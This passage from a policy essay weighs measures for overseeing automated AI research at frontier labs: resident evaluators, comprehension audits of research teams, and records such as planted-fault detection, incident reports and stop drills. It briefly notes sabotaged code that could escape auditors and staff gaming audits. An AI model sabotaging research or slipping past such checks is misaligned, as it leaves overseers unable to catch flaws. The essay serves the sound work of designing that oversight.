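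An embedded evaluator would stay at the company, an arrangement Chan, Winter and colleagues compare with the work of two American regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks. Someone who is there every week can see whether reviewers are reading the code and whether managers waive the rules before a deadline, while a visiting auditor sees mainly what the company has prepared. Chan, Winter and colleagues also suggest that governments could require independent tests before a company uses a new model internally, because risks from automated research begin with internal use.

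Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI has promised access for outside auditors. METR's visit to Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, and the outside investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack lasted six days. Neither provided the continuing access a resident inspector has.

The host companies also kept a lot of control. Anthropic redacted METR's report and dropped one planned check, and OpenAI set the period that its investigators examined. Embedded evaluators would not depend on the company's goodwill if they had a legal right to choose what they examine and to send a regulator whatever the company withholds from the public.

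Evaluators who work beside a company's team every day may come to share its assumptions, and some will hope for a job at the company. Rotating evaluators between companies would help with the first problem but could spread trade secrets. Paying them from a levy on all large developers, rather than through a contract with one, would make it harder for a company to punish a critical report.

### Comprehension audits

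Access to records does not show whether anyone understands the research. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this directly, as a university does when it examines a thesis. Their comprehension audit works as follows:

1. Independent auditors follow the company's research and choose a contribution, meaning a piece of work that changes its products or its beliefs. This could be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains models. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs.
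2. The auditors study the work and arrange a meeting with the people responsible for it.
3. The team explains the work and answers questions without help from AI. No single person has to know everything, but somebody on the team has to understand each important part.
4. The auditors grade the answers. They expect a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and how the team did the work, and good familiarity with the findings and analysis. They do not expect the team to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field knows.
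5. If the team fails, it stops developing that contribution and holds back any release that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. It can appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything, has to withdraw affected releases, and must add safeguards.

The hypothetical team from earlier filtered near-duplicate documents out of its training data. An auditor might ask how the program decides that two documents match, whether it would delete a translation, and how the team ruled out leaked test questions. Answering "The agent checked that" would not be enough, but the team would not have to explain how removing duplicates changed the model's internal workings.

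Bodkin and colleagues argue that a failed audit gives a clear reason to stop, whereas measures of automation have no obvious danger level. Somebody still has to judge what counts as a thorough understanding when setting the pass mark. Two groups of auditors could separately examine some of the same contributions to see how often they agree.

Audits would take a moderate amount of staff time. Suppose two auditors each spend three days on a contribution, and four researchers each spend a day preparing for and attending the meeting. Each audit would then take ten working days, so ten audits a month would occupy the equivalent of about five full-time staff. A company with 1,000 researchers would lose more time to delays after failed audits. It may also be hard to find auditors who understand the latest methods and do not work for a competitor.

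Ten audits a month would probably reveal a widespread problem but miss a rare one. If nobody properly understood a fifth of the company's contributions, there would be an 89% chance of at least one failed audit in the first month. If the problem affected only one contribution in a hundred, the chance would be about 10%. Auditors should therefore examine the most consequential work, such as changes to a large training run, more often than the rest.

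Staff could try to game the audits, most obviously by having an AI system coach them the night before. Giving short notice would limit this, as would asking about a changed version of the work, such as what would happen if the threshold for a match were lower. Managers could also divide a difficult project into simple pieces that are each easy to explain. Bodkin and colleagues guard against this by defining a contribution by its purpose rather than its size.

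Some preparation for an audit would be welcome, because people who expect questions may take more care to understand their work. But someone who learns how an experiment worked only after the company has acted on it learns too late to catch a mistake, so for the largest decisions the audit should come before approval.

A team that passes a comprehension audit could still have built something dangerous, or could understand a sabotaged program without noticing the sabotage. The audits would therefore supplement safety tests, monitoring and planted faults, but could not replace any of them.

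### What each side would collect

Someone who expects a sharp rise wants warning before the research speeds up. The most useful records would be estimates of the returns to research effort, a list of the tasks that still need people, and the training time for each new generation. On this view, independent tests before internal use matter a lot, because a dangerous model could help build its successor before any customer saw it. Christiano, who argued in 2018 that AI would transform the economy gradually, now expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two. He calls for transparency, shared safety standards and probably an immediate slowdown.

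Someone who expects gradual growth cares more about how well safeguards adapt. They would want several years of data on defects and near misses, and on whether each failure led to a lasting change. They would also want to know how much authority hospitals, banks and governments give AI systems. Hyperdimensional describes current policy as relying on "faith in the frontier labs" but doubts that policymakers could design good standards yet. Reporting could give them the evidence to design better ones.

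Both sides could use the following records.

| Record | Use if risk rises sharply | Use if risk grows gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Work and decisions that AI handles | Shows which human tasks remain | Shows where to add checks |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | Reveals acceleration early | Shows whether obstacles are slowing progress |
| Review coverage and time to find planted faults | Warns that flaws could reach the next model | Shows whether oversight is adapting |
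| Incidents and near misses | May be the only warning | Teach companies what to fix |
| Permissions and stop drills | Help people halt research if other checks fail | Limit the damage while companies learn |

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets out tests for a sensible policy, and this common core would meet most of them. One test is that a policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research proves harmless. The common core would meet it because companies would gain from finding defects sooner anyway.

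Another test is that a policy should not put cautious companies at a disadvantage, and careless reporting rules could fail it. A company that searches hard for incidents will report more of them than one that barely looks, so ranking companies by the number of incidents would reward neglect. The regulator should instead compare how many planted faults each company catches, and penalise failure to report an incident more heavily than the incident itself.

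Companies could begin with permission lists and questions about AI's part in major decisions, since these need little new software. Sampling work for defects and staging realistic sabotage will take longer to set up, and the regulator would need several months of results before it could tell a company like A from one like B.
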